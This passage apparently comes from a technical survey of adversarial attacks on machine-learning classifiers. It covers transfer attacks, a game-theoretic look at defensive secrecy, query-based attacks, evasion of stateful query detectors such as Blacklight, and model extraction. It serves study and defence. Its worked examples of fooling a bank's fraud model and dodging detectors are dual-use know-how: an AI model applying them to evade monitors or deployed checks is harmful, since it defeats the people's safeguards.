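The first two rows show that fitting the surrogate too closely can make an attack transfer less well. The plain ten-step attack fooled the surrogate, ResNet-50, on 99.6% of images, against 49.2% for the single-step attack, but it fooled the transformers less often. Momentum, varied inputs and multiple surrogates all improved transfer substantially under the same settings.

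Many later refinements do not improve transfer. Variance tuning, which steadies each step by sampling gradients around the current image, averages 46.7% on the same four transformers. Two other methods, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, reach only 21.4% and 25.3%. Several newer ways of varying the inputs also do no better than the version that uses several resized images. Wang and colleagues conclude that adjusting the weight or gradient of each surrogate works better than plain averaging, but their results barely support this. Three methods that make such adjustments score between 54.1% and 55.3% on the transformers, almost the same as plain averaging, and a fourth scores 39.7%.

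Some recent methods are much stronger. MEF, which averages 81.6%, looks for changes that still fool the surrogate when varied slightly, so they are likely to fool a target with a slightly different decision boundary too. OPS, the best in the benchmark, combines many input transformations with small random changes and averages 94.8% using ResNet-50 alone. Results from older attacks can therefore badly understate what an attacker can now do with one surrogate, at least against undefended image classifiers.

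It is harder to say how much of this progress comes from better ideas, because ten steps can involve very different amounts of computation. A method that averages 20 versions of an image at each step calculates 20 times as many gradients as one that uses a single version. For this reason, Liu, Ye and colleagues propose comparing methods at equal N, and Wang and colleagues ask researchers to report how much computation their methods use. The distinction matters less to the firm that owns the target, because the attacker does all the extra computation on their own machine, where the firm can't see or limit it.

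## How much does secrecy help against an attacker who never queries the model?

An attacker who never queries the target model has to develop the attack on a surrogate model and gets no feedback until the real attempt. Secrecy should help most against this attacker, because wrong guesses about the target make the surrogate less like it, and the attacker can't correct them before the attempt. How much secrecy helps depends on how much each wrong guess lowers the attack's chance of success.

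### What a wrong guess costs

Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) studied this question in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* after trying to test models that large technology companies offer through public interfaces, without knowing what data to train a surrogate on. The acronym DUMB covers three things an attacker may get wrong: the source of the dataset, the model's architecture, and the balance between classes in the training data. Each can match the target or not, which makes eight cases.

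The researchers chose three tasks in which a network tells two kinds of image apart: bicycles and motorbikes, cats and dogs, men and women. For each task they collected 10,000 pictures through Google and another 10,000 through Bing. They trained 72 models in all, using three architectures (AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG11) and varying the share of the smaller class in the training data from 50% down to 20%. They used each model as a surrogate to create altered images with seven attacks, then tried those images on all the models for the same task. For comparison, they tried six crude edits, such as blurring the picture or covering part of it with a black square.

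A wrong architecture weakened the attacks most. They did better in the four cases where surrogate and target shared an architecture, including the two where the training pictures came from different search engines. Alecci and colleagues describe the attacks in the other four cases as almost unsuccessful. The crude edits, which need no surrogate, beat the calculated attacks in 79 to 101 of 336 comparisons per task, and more often when the architectures differed.

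Szegedy and colleagues found instead that training data mattered more than architecture on handwritten digits. But they changed only the sizes of the layers, whereas AlexNet, ResNet and VGG are quite different designs. Alecci and colleagues also fine-tuned pretrained networks, so a surrogate with the right architecture probably started from the same public weights as its target. If so, part of the benefit of matching the architecture came from guessing which public model the target was based on.

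The effect of using the wrong data source is harder to judge. The paper's closest comparison is between attacks from Bing-trained surrogates on Google-trained targets and attacks in the opposite direction. The sources differ in both directions, so the comparison shows which direction is easier but not how much a mismatch weakens an attack.

The result on class balance may matter more for fraud. When one class made up only 20% of the target's training data, attackers could reliably disguise its members as the larger class, whatever the balance of the surrogate's data. Disguising members of the larger class as the smaller one was extremely difficult. Fraud is rare among payments, so passing it off as legitimate is the easier direction, unless the bank has rebalanced its training data.

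Alecci and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are somewhat toy-like. Their seven attacks were also mostly old, and the only one designed to transfer, TIFGSM, outperformed the others in most cases. Newer attacks transfer between architectures much more easily. OPS, for example, achieved 94.8% success against vision transformers. A secret architecture therefore probably protects an undefended model less today than this experiment suggests.

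A more recent test found a smaller penalty. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, attacked five models that distinguish doctored faces from real ones. With PGD, an attack that takes repeated small steps, the success rate fell from 99.6% with white-box access to 89.8% when the surrogate had a different architecture. The success rates of two other attacks fell further, from 71.7% to 56.5% and from 85.8% to 59.9%. On a second collection of faces, PGD succeeded about two-thirds of the time whether or not the architectures matched. That second result doesn't measure the value of secret training data, because the surrogates and targets had all trained on the first collection.

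Secrecy helps more when the attacker needs one particular error. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that a chosen wrong answer rarely carries over to another model, and the conditions for success suggest why. Let sⱼ be the target's score for answer j, with the highest score deciding the output, and let y be the right answer. An attacker who will accept any error needs

sⱼ > s_y for at least one wrong answer j

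while an attacker who wants the answer t needs

sₜ > sⱼ for every other answer j

When a model chooses among ten answers, an attacker who accepts any error needs only one of the nine wrong answers to score higher than the right one, but an attacker who wants a particular answer t needs t to score higher than all nine others. The targeted attack can fail if the surrogate misjudges even one of those nine comparisons. An attacker who accepts any error can also push the input towards the nearest wrong answer, and two models trained for the same task will often agree on which answer that is. A trader who wants a rival's model to buy when it should hold can't settle for the nearest wrong answer, and could lose money if the model sells instead.

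### Hiding whether the model has a defence

A firm can also hide whether it has trained the model to resist attacks. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, estimates how much this secrecy helps.

The researchers collected 190 image classifiers and dropped nine that were incompatible with one or more of their nine attacks. Of the remaining 181, they used 18 as surrogates and the rest as targets. The defended models came from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for models built to withstand adversarial examples. Attackers could change each pixel by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255 for CIFAR-10, and by at most 4 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The table shows the average share of images that the targets misclassified. The figures under attack come from the paper's conference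 version.

| Images | Target | No attack | Undefended surrogate | Defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Undefended | 6.0% | 77.4% | 25.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Defended | 12.3% | 14.8% | 20.4% |
| ImageNet | Undefended | 24.2% | 57.4% | 31.3% |
| ImageNet | Defended | 28.3% | 30.0% | 32.3% |

In every row, the attacker does better when the surrogate matches the target. The gap can be much wider for a strong attack. VNI-FGSM, which combines momentum with variance tuning, raised the error rate of defended CIFAR-10 models by 3.4 points with an undefended surrogate and by 17.2 points with a defended one. BIA and SSAH did not follow this pattern on ImageNet, but they were the weakest of the nine attacks.

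The attacker doesn't have to know which defence the target uses. Fenaux and colleagues tested ten defended surrogates, from the least to the most robust, and found no clear link between a surrogate's robustness and how well its attacks transferred. Any defended surrogate may therefore be good enough, so the only useful secret is whether the target has a defence at all.

Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) had already found in *RobustBlack* that matching the surrogate to the target helps the attacker. In their ImageNet tests, robust surrogates raised success rates against robust targets by an average of 6.49 percentage points. The defences had a far larger effect. The success rate of LGV, one of the strongest transfer attacks, dropped from 87.39% to 2.17% when the target used a defence from 2020.

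### What the secret is worth

Fenaux and colleagues treat the choice as a game. The defender deploys a defended or an undefended model, the attacker picks a defended or an undefended surrogate, and the attacker's payoff is the percentage of images that the target misreads. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side gains, the other loses. These are the payoffs for VNI-FGSM on ImageNet:

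| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended surrogate | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Defended surrogate | 34.84 | 36.41 |

A defender who always defends will face a defended surrogate and suffer 36.41% errors. It can do slightly better by occasionally deploying an undefended model, on which that surrogate works less well. Let q be the probability that the target is undefended. The attacker can then expect

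with an undefended surrogate: 58.16q + 30.01(1 − q)

with a defended surrogate: 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q)

The attacker will use whichever is larger, so the defender wants to make the larger one as small as possible. It does this by setting q to 6.40/29.72, or 21.53%, where both equal 36.07. If the defender has to reveal its choice, its best option is to defend and accept 36.41. Keeping the choice secret therefore lowers the result by 0.34 points, or about 17 of the 5,000 test images.

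The benefit was similarly small for the other attacks. Across the 18 combinations of attack and image collection, secrecy helped the defender by 0.02 to 1.04 points in 11 and not at all in the other seven. When the attacker could also choose among all nine attacks, secrecy helped by 0.18 points on ImageNet and not at all on CIFAR-10.

Defending a model protects it far more than hiding that it has a defence. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who uses VNI-FGSM and matches the target causes an error rate of 85.55% on undefended models and 29.47% on defended ones, a difference of 56 points. The corresponding difference on ImageNet is almost 22 points.

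Secrecy seems to help more when the attacker wrongly assumes that the target is undefended. That mistake lowers the error rate the attacker causes from 36.41% to 30.01% on ImageNet, and from 29.47% to 15.68% on CIFAR-10. But the attacker can easily guess correctly, because a sensible defender facing such attacks usually defends. In the ImageNet game, the attacker's best strategy is to use a defended surrogate about 95% of the time.

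Even the 0.34 points depend on how one counts errors. The payoffs include errors that the models make without any attack, at rates of 24.22% for undefended ImageNet models and 28.34% for defended ones. With these subtracted, VNI-FGSM adds 33.94 points to an undefended target's error rate when the surrogate is undefended and 10.62 when it is defended. It adds only 1.67 and 8.07 points, respectively, to a defended target's error rate. By this count, defending is the better choice whichever surrogate the attacker uses, so the defender has no reason to randomise and secrecy gives no benefit. Under the original count, the defender gained from occasionally using an undefended model only because such models are more accurate on ordinary images.

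A firm does care about ordinary accuracy, however, and most of its inputs are not attacks. Suppose that a share a of the inputs are attacks and that every error costs the same. Then

total error rate = error rate without attack + a × errors added by the attack

With the ImageNet figures, if a is below about 13%, the undefended model makes fewer total errors whichever surrogate the attacker uses, so the firm should not defend at all and again gains nothing by hiding its choice. Above 13%, secrecy has some value, peaking at about 0.8 points when a is about 16%. A bank would have to weight the errors by cost, since a missed fraud may cost much more than a blocked payment.

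### Hiding a policy or hiding a draw

Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can be at odds with security. Their game supports this only in a narrow sense, because a transparent defender can announce a fixed choice but not a random policy. They state this restriction openly, and it accounts for everything the defender loses by being transparent.

If the defender instead announces that it will deploy an undefended model with probability 21.53%, and hides only the result of the draw, the attacker can work out the two expected payoffs above. Both are still 36.07, so knowing the policy doesn't help the attacker. By the minimax theorem, a player who uses the best random policy in any zero-sum game of this kind loses nothing if the opponent knows that policy.

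The policy can therefore be public, and only the draw has to stay secret, like the key in Kerckhoffs's principle. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025) makes the same division in its definition of a defence, where the rule for flagging suspicious inputs is public and only a string that the rule uses is private.

As a key, though, this draw is very weak. By Shannon's measure, extended to unequal chances, it hides about 0.75 bits, less than a coin toss. An attacker who can try again may not need to guess it. Suppose that a bank draws afresh for each payment and that a fraudster has an altered payment that fools only the undefended model. Each attempt has a 21.53% chance of success, so the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 91%. If the bank instead keeps the same draw for many payments, a fraudster who finds out which model is running can exploit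 it until the next draw.

A hidden draw is also useless if one change to the input works whatever the result. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, tested a defence that randomly resizes and pads each image before classifying it. An earlier attack, built on 21 fixed combinations of resizing and padding, left the model with 36% accuracy on ImageNet. Uesato and colleagues instead looked for a change that does well on average over all the draws:

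maximise E_r[L(f_r(x + δ), y)]

where r is the random draw, f_r the model that results from it, and E_r the average over draws. Accuracy fell to about 1%, although the attacker did not know which draw the model would make. In the game, randomising helped because neither surrogate was the better choice against both kinds of target. Resizing an image in different ways apparently did not create differences of that kind.

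The game also leaves out what may be the largest benefit of secrecy, which is preventing white-box attacks. Fenaux and colleagues assume that keeping a model secret prevents these attacks and that query limits largely stop query attacks. Their results are only about revealing whether the model has a defence. Publishing the weights would give the attacker a new option that is not in the payoff table, and the minimax argument doesn't account for the harm from that. Query limits may also be less effective than they assume. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer* reports that starting from a transfer attack makes query attacks markedly more efficient, so a limit that stops a query attack alone may not stop the combination.

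### Models that resist transfer attacks but are not robust

When a transfer attack fails, the target may have few adversarial examples, or it may have many that the surrogate did not lead the attacker to. Uesato and colleagues define a quantity that separates these possibilities. Let L be the model's average loss on the worst version of each input within the allowed distance, and L̂ its average loss under one particular attack. Then

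obscurity to that attack = L − L̂

No attack can do more damage than the worst allowed change, so L̂ is never greater than L. A model with high obscurity to an attack has many weaknesses that this attack misses. L is usually too hard to calculate, but any stronger attack gives a lower bound on L, and therefore on the obscurity.

They applied this idea to several published defences. The transfer attacks in the table below used a surrogate that lacked the defence or, for random resizing, only approximated it. The direct attacks targeted the whole system, including the defence.

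| Defence | Accuracy under a transfer attack | Accuracy under a direct attack |
|---|---|---|
| A network that cleans the image before classification | 75% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves the image towards what is typical of the training data | 75% | about 10% |
| Random resizing and padding | 36% | about 1% |
| JPEG compression | 15% | 0% |

The cleaning network had won a competition in which it faced more than 100 attacks by people who did not know the defence. When Uesato and colleagues tested it, a transfer attack built on the same classifier without the cleaning step hardly reduced accuracy. They then calculated the harmful changes for the cleaning network and the classifier as a single network. This attack reduced accuracy to 0% without changing any pixel by more than 2 on the scale of 0 to 255.

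Such a model would be protected only as long as attackers lacked the right surrogate. If someone leaked the weights or built a close enough copy of the whole system, accuracy under attack could fall from 75% to 0%. A firm using the model would see transfer attacks fail and might wrongly conclude that it was robust.

Testing with more surrogates reduces this risk but cannot remove it, because an attacker may have a surrogate that works better than any the firm tried. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, argue that nobody can test every surrogate an attacker might use. They propose including at least one that processes inputs much as the target does and at least one that processes them quite differently. This is sensible, but they report no experiments.

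White-box tests are more informative than black-box tests. Djilani and colleagues found that models optimised to withstand strong white-box attacks also resisted black-box attacks better, whereas the cleaning network resisted transfer attacks but had no white-box robustness.

An attacker does not always need white-box access to expose such a weakness. Uesato and colleagues attacked PixelDefend and JPEG compression using only the model's scores.

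## What can an attacker do with the model's answers alone?

Scores were enough for Uesato and colleagues because an attacker can use them to measure the target's gradient from outside. The simplest way is by finite differences. The attacker sends an input x, then raises one feature by a small amount h, sends it again and compares the two scores:

slope for feature j ≈ (score with feature j raised by h − original score) / h

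The fraudulent payment in the two-feature example has x₁ = 1.2, x₂ = 1.1 and a score of 0.3. Raising x₁ by 0.01 gives a score of 0.32, so the slope is 0.02/0.01 = 2, which is the bank's secret weight on x₁. Raising only x₂ by 0.01 gives 0.29, so the weight on x₂ is −1. The attacker needs one query for the starting point and one for each feature, or 31 queries for a model with 30 features.

Images have far more features. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so estimating a single gradient would take about 150,000 queries, and a neural network's gradient changes as the attacker alters the image. Later attacks use a rough gradient or none at all.

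### Attacks that use scores

NES, which Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2018, nudges all the features at once in random directions. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, give its estimate of the gradient as

g ≈ (1/(σm)) Σ L(x + σuᵢ, y) uᵢ

where u₁ to u_m are the random directions and σ sets the size of the nudge. The directions that raise the loss most get the most weight.

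A rough calculation shows why this saves so many queries. Suppose that the loss is close to a straight slope around x and that the directions are at right angles to one another. With n features, each direction captures on average 1/n of the gradient's squared length, so after m queries the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is about

cos θ ≈ √(m/n)

As with a transferred attack, the change must then be 1/cos θ times as large as the white-box minimum. An attacker who can accept a change ten times the minimum needs a cosine of only 0.1, which takes n/100 queries, or about 1,500 for the photograph. At twenty times the minimum, fewer than 400 queries are enough. So the models that a tiny white-box change can fool also take the fewest queries to attack.

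Square Attack doesn't need the model's gradient. It changes random square patches of the image, keeps a change if it moves the model's score toward a wrong answer, and uses smaller patches over time. In *Contract And Conquer*, Chistyakova and Pautov (2026) allowed it 500 queries for each of 100 ImageNet photographs. It fooled ResNet-50 on 98% of them but ViT-B, a vision transformer, on only 26%.

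A firm can make such attacks harder through the way it trains the model, but this may leave the model more vulnerable to transfer attacks. Zimmer and Karame (2026), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, varied the learning rate, which sets how far training adjusts the weights at each step. A higher rate improved robustness to Square Attack by up to 28%, whereas a lower rate improved robustness to transfer attacks by up to 64%. They attribute this to a higher rate producing a smoother model, one whose loss has less curvature. Fooling a smooth model takes a larger change to the input, but its gradients are more like those of a typical surrogate, which helps transfer attacks. They also found settings that improved robustness to both attacks.

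### Attacks that use decisions

When the target returns only "blocked" or "allowed", a small change to the input usually leaves the answer the same, so the attacker can't tell which changes help. Decision-based attacks therefore start from an input that is already allowed and move it towards the one the attacker wants to get through.

In the fraud example, an attacker can keep x₂ at 1.1 and find the boundary by binary search on x₁. The bank blocks the payment at x₁ = 1.2 and allows it at 0.5, so the attacker repeatedly tries the midpoint of the remaining interval. The bank allows 0.85 and 1.025, blocks 1.1125 and 1.06875, and allows 1.046875. After these five queries, the attacker knows that the boundary, which is actually at 1.05, lies between 1.047 and 1.069.

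This gives one point on the boundary, but others may be closer to the original payment. HopSkipJump looks for them by making m small random changes u₁ to u_m around the point it has found and averaging the results:

direction ≈ (1/m) Σ zᵢuᵢ

where zᵢ is +1 if the target allows the changed input and −1 if it blocks it. The average points into the allowed region. The attacker takes a step that way, searches back towards the original input for a new boundary point, and repeats. The older Boundary Attack instead wanders along the boundary at random and keeps the steps that bring it closer.

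The Boundary Attack originally needed more than 100,000 queries to reliably find small changes to an input that fool the model. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) measured how many queries several attacks needed against a ResNet-50. It also counted "flagged" queries, which the model put in the class the attacker was trying to escape. The table gives medians.

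| Attack | Size of change reached | Queries | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | Total length 10 | 9,731 | 51% |
| Boundary Attack | Total length 10 | 4,555 | 84% |
| HopSkipJump | Total length 10 | 1,752 | 54% |
| HopSkipJump | At most 8/255 per colour value | 3,591 | 50% |
| RayS | At most 8/255 per colour value | 328 | 74% |

A change with a total length of 10, spread evenly over the photograph, alters each colour value by between 6 and 7 on the 0 to 255 scale. RayS needs so few queries because it always moves every value up or down by the same amount, so it only has to search for a better pattern of ups and downs.

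Both of the 2026 papers cap their attacks at about 500 queries. With that many, HopSkipJump's changes to ResNet-50's inputs still had an average length of 49 in Chistyakova and Pautov's tests, compared with 10 in the table. Its 100% success rate means little, because the attack starts from a misclassified input and uses more queries to make the change smaller.

### What a surrogate adds

An attacker with a surrogate has a useful direction before sending any queries. By the formula above, a surrogate whose gradient has a cosine of 0.2 with the target's is as useful as 0.04n random directions, or about 6,000 queries for the photograph. The attacker can start from that direction and use queries only to correct the surrogate's errors.

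An attacker can also use the target's answers to improve the surrogate. In Chistyakova and Pautov's method, Contract And Conquer, the attacker sends the target the image they want to alter and 299 similar ones, then trains a small surrogate on the answers. They attack the surrogate and try the result on the target. If the target isn't fooled, they add the failed example and the target's answer to the training data, retrain the surrogate, and search again in a smaller region around the failed example.

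They prove that this fools the target within a fixed number of rounds, roughly

ln(rγ/κ) / ln(1/t)

where r is the largest change allowed at the start, t the factor by which the search shrinks, γ the fastest rate at which the surrogate's output can change, and κ the margin by which the surrogate must prefer its answer on every training example. The proof works by bringing successive examples closer together. Eventually the new one is within κ/γ of the last, too close for the surrogate to give them different answers. So if the surrogate gets the new example wrong, it must have given the same wrong answer to the last one. But its training made it agree with the target there, which means that the target had already been fooled.

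The proof assumes that the attack on the surrogate succeeds in every round. If the target is right everywhere in the region, that attack must eventually fail, because otherwise the proof would imply a mistake that doesn't exist. The guarantee therefore covers only targets that make a mistake somewhere in the region. Its limit on the number of rounds may also be loose. With the paper's values of r = 0.125 and t = 0.99, and a ratio γ/κ of 100 chosen for illustration, the limit is about 250 rounds, more than the 200 queries that remain from a budget of 500.

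The method fooled both ImageNet targets on all 100 photographs, with smaller changes per colour value than the rival attacks. But the largest change to any value still averaged 31 to 42 on a scale of 0 to 255, well above the limit of 8 that many tests use. In three of the four ImageNet experiments, this average exceeded r, and the paper does not explain why.

### Watching for similar queries

All of these attacks send the target many inputs that are nearly the same, and the firm can look for that pattern. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed a detector that remembers past queries, and several similar detectors followed. They reduce each query to a short description and compare it with stored ones. If the match is too close, they may refuse the query or ban the account.

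One of these detectors, Blacklight, keeps a single store for all users, so an attacker gains nothing by opening more accounts. Its designers reported that no attack succeeded against it. They estimated that even the fastest attack would take about three years if the attacker waited for the store's daily reset after each detection.

Feng and colleagues then attacked Blacklight and three other detectors with methods that adapt to the detector. Their main observation was that each refusal helps the attacker work out which queries the detector treats as similar. Ordinary attacks on Blacklight had a success rate of 0%, but with adaptation, at least one attack reached 98% or more on each of the three image collections. Three of their six attacks also succeeded every time against a detector for industrial malware. Stricter settings for Blacklight did not solve the problem.

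The detectors made attacks only slightly more expensive. Feng and colleagues estimated that the extra queries would cost $1 to $18 on commercial services. Ordinary attacks needed fewer than 25 accounts to get past a detector that banned accounts, and Square Attack needed two.

Newer detectors reportedly withstand such attacks. *AdvQDet* (2024) reports catching six adaptive attacks within three queries on average, and *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that Feng and colleagues' method succeeds against its detector only by adding a great deal of noise. Both results come from the designers' own tests, and Blacklight looked just as good in its designers' tests. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes a randomised decision-based attack that evades Blacklight, which caught the rival attacks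 in 95% to 100% of cases. Relying on any detector would be unwise until outsiders have tried to beat it.

Even a good detector has to tolerate honest users who repeat themselves. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on how many attacks a detector can catch at a given rate of false alarms. False alarms could be a problem for a bank, whose customers make the same rent payments every month. Stateful detection does nothing against a pure transfer attack, which sends the target only the finished input. The 2019 proposal therefore combined it with a separate defence against transfer attacks.

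### What a flagged query costs

Counting queries treats them all alike, but a social network hardly notices another holiday photo, while a few banned images can lose a user the account. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that researchers should score attacks by

cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged

where c₀ is the basic cost of any query and c_flagged the much larger extra cost of a flagged one. By this measure, the attacks in the table look poor, because at least half of their queries are flagged. Score-based attacks may be worse. They usually start from the forbidden input, so almost every query is flagged until the attack succeeds.

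An attacker can reduce the number of flagged queries by searching more cautiously. In the fraud example, the binary search located the boundary in five queries, two of which the bank blocked. Suppose the fraudster instead raises the amount from 0.5 in steps of 0.02. The bank allows 27 payments and blocks the 28th, at 1.06. This locates the boundary about as precisely with one blocked payment instead of two, but takes 28 queries instead of five. Debenedetti and colleagues compare this search to finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall when you have only one egg to break.

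They tested the idea on a commercial detector of sexual images. Ordinary RayS used 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged. Their cautious version used 311, of which 79 were flagged. The altered images were visibly distorted but still recognisable. Suppose that each query costs a tenth of a cent and that every flagged query costs the attacker an account:

| Price of an account | Ordinary RayS | Cautious RayS |
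|---|---|---|
| $5 | $860 | $395 |
| $500 | $86,000 | $39,500 |

The queries cost about 30 cents at most, so nearly all the expense comes from replacing accounts. Real platforms may be more lenient. Meta's published policy restricts an account for a day after seven violations. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate that the attacks would need about 25 and 12 accounts under this policy.

The cautious version of HopSkipJump cuts flagged queries from 953 to about 610, but needs more than 1.1 million extra queries to do so. Based on these figures, it saves money only if a flagged query costs at least 3,300 times as much as an ordinary one. The estimated ratio on social networks is between 1,000 and 10,000, so the cautious version may or may not save money there.

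*Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) makes the same point with accounts. On X, which allows 2,400 posts a day, 100 flagged queries might use up 10 accounts, while the million ordinary queries sent with them would use up about 400 if the attacker opens a new account at each daily limit. The paper's attacks count each flagged query as c ordinary ones, and test a point 1/(c + 1) of the way from the allowed end of the interval instead of halfway. They also take most of their random samples on the allowed side of the boundary. When a flagged query counted as 100 or 1,000 ordinary ones, this sampling alone reduced the size of the change by about 40% for the same weighted total of queries.

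### When a query limit is a real barrier

An attacker who needs 500 queries can get around a limit of 100 per account by using five accounts, so the limit's value depends on how hard it is to obtain more accounts. If an email address is enough, the limit adds little protection. If the firm checks identity documents and can link a new account to a banned customer, each additional account requires another person's identity, and the $500 in the table may be too low.

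Delay can also help, because parts of an attack have to happen in order. In the binary search, the attacker needs the answer to the first query before choosing the second. If a firm released its decisions once a day, a ten-step search would take ten days, and an attack with twenty such searches would take more than six months. The attacker could shorten this by sending many queries at once, but would then need more queries and probably more accounts. Changing the model during the attack can also make earlier answers less useful. But a payment system that has to approve purchases in seconds can't delay its decisions by a day.

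The cost of failure matters most when the attacker incurs it again for every input. A search that finds a change that works on only one payment adds to the cost of each attempt. If the attacker finds a change that works on many payments, or uses the answers to build a copy of the model, the search adds only to the one-off cost F.

None of these barriers helps if the attacker can test images elsewhere. The vendor of the commercial image detector that Debenedetti and colleagues attacked charges the same for every query and expects customers to submit sexual images, so flagged queries carry no penalty. A platform that rents such a detector may ban users after a few violations, but an attacker who knows which detector it uses can open an account with the vendor, run the whole search there and upload only the image that passes.

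## How much of a hidden model can be recovered from its answers?

A query attack gives the attacker hundreds or thousands of inputs and the target's answers to them. The answers also reveal information about the model itself. An attacker who chooses inputs to extract that information can build a copy of the model and do the rest of the work offline. The number of answers needed depends on what the copy is for.

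*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) separates three goals of model extraction. The strictest is to recover the target's parameters, or at least a set that computes exactly the same function. The second, fidelity, is to agree with the target on most inputs of interest, including those the target gets wrong. The third, task accuracy, is to do the job about as well as the target, whether or not the two models make the same mistakes.

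Suppose a bank's fraud model is right on 95 payments out of 100. A copy that is also right on 95 could disagree with the bank's model on as many as ten. Those disagreements wouldn't matter to a competitor who just wants a working fraud detector, but they would matter to a fraudster, who needs to know which frauds the bank's model misses.

### Solving for the weights

Logistic regression, a common choice for credit scores, is one of the easiest models to copy. With two features it computes a probability

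p = 1/(1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b))

and a little algebra turns this into a linear equation:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

The left side is called the log-odds. An attacker who sees p can calculate it, and so can find all three secret numbers with three queries.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Model's answer | Log-odds | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | b = 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | w₁ = 1 |
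| (0, 1) | 0.269 | −1 | w₂ = −1 |

A model with n features has n + 1 unknown numbers, so recovering them takes n + 1 well-chosen queries. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) used this approach against commercial prediction services in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's software send inputs to a hosted model and get answers back.

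The firm can give less exact answers, for example by rounding to one decimal place. The attacker then sees 0.5, 0.7 and 0.3, and estimates weights of 0.85 and −0.85. Many other weights would give the same rounded answers, and the first could be anywhere from 0.42 to 1.30. To narrow this range, the attacker keeps x₂ at zero and uses binary search to find the values of x₁ where the answer switches from 0.6 to 0.7 and from 0.7 to 0.8. The switches happen at probabilities of 0.65 and 0.75, whose log-odds differ by 0.48. The two values of x₁ are also 0.48 apart, so the first weight is 1.

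If the firm returns only decisions, an attacker cannot recover the overall size of the weights, however many decisions it sees. Suppose the firm blocks a payment whenever p is above 0.5. The attacker can find the boundary, the line x₁ = x₂, but weights of 10 and −10 would produce the same line. The attacker also cannot tell whether the model gave a blocked payment a probability of 0.51 or 0.99.

For a model with 30 features, and with ten queries for each binary search, the costs are roughly as follows.

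| What the model returns | What the attacker can recover | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Exact probabilities | All 31 numbers | 31 |
| Rounded probabilities | All 31 numbers, approximately | About 310 |
| Decisions only | The boundary, approximately | About 300 |

Rounding and hiding scores therefore add a few hundred queries to the attack. A fraudster may not need those extra queries. In the two-feature example, the weights estimated from three rounded answers point in exactly the right direction. Even if the true weights were the ones least favourable to the fraudster that still fit those answers, the cosine between the estimated and true directions would be 0.89, and the fraudster would need a change only about 12% larger than if they knew the exact weights.

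### Finding the kinks in a neural network

A neural network is harder to solve for, but the output of many networks is made of straight pieces. Their neurons use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. As an input changes, the network's output follows a straight line until a neuron switches on or off, when the slope changes abruptly.

Take a network with one feature and two neurons:

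f(x) = 2 max(0, x − 1) − 3 max(0, x − 4)

An attacker who measures the slope near x = 0, 2 and 5 gets 0, 2 and −1. Extending the three straight pieces until they meet shows that the kinks are at exactly 1 and 4. The slope rises by 2 at the first kink and falls by 3 at the second, and these two positions and two slope changes describe the whole function. The attacker still can't recover every parameter, because max(0, 2x − 2) is the same as 2 max(0, x − 1). The factor of 2 could be applied before or after the neuron, and the copy behaves the same either way.

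With many features, the change in the gradient at a kink reveals the incoming weights of the neuron that switched, up to a scale. The attacker can recover the first layer this way, calculate its output, and then do the same for the next layer. In 2019 researchers first showed how to do this for a two-layer network whose gradients the attacker could see. Jagielski and colleagues then replaced the gradients with finite differences, which the attacker calculates by nudging an input and comparing the scores. Others extended the attack to deeper networks. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* recovered a digit classifier with about 100,000 parameters using about three million queries, or about 30 per parameter.

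An attacker can also recover a model's parameters from its decisions alone, because the decision boundary bends wherever a neuron switches on or off. In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2025) used these bends to extract nearly a million parameters from an image classifier with 832 neurons in four hidden layers.

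Commercial language models are far larger than these networks, and size is only one obstacle to recovering them. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) point out in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that language models take words as input, so an attacker can't make tiny changes to it. These models also contain components that the kink method can't handle, and they report their outputs with limited precision. A small network that scores payments from numerical features has fewer of these obstacles, so I would not take the safety of large language models as evidence that a bank's model is safe.

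### Training a substitute

An attacker who does not need an exact copy of the model can train an approximate one. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2017) start with a small set of inputs, have the target label them, and train a surrogate model on the labels. They then use the surrogate's gradients to create a new input from each existing one, moving it in a direction where the surrogate's answer changes quickly. The target labels the new inputs, and they retrain the surrogate on the enlarged set. Each round doubles the number of inputs, so 100 inputs become 800 after three rounds.

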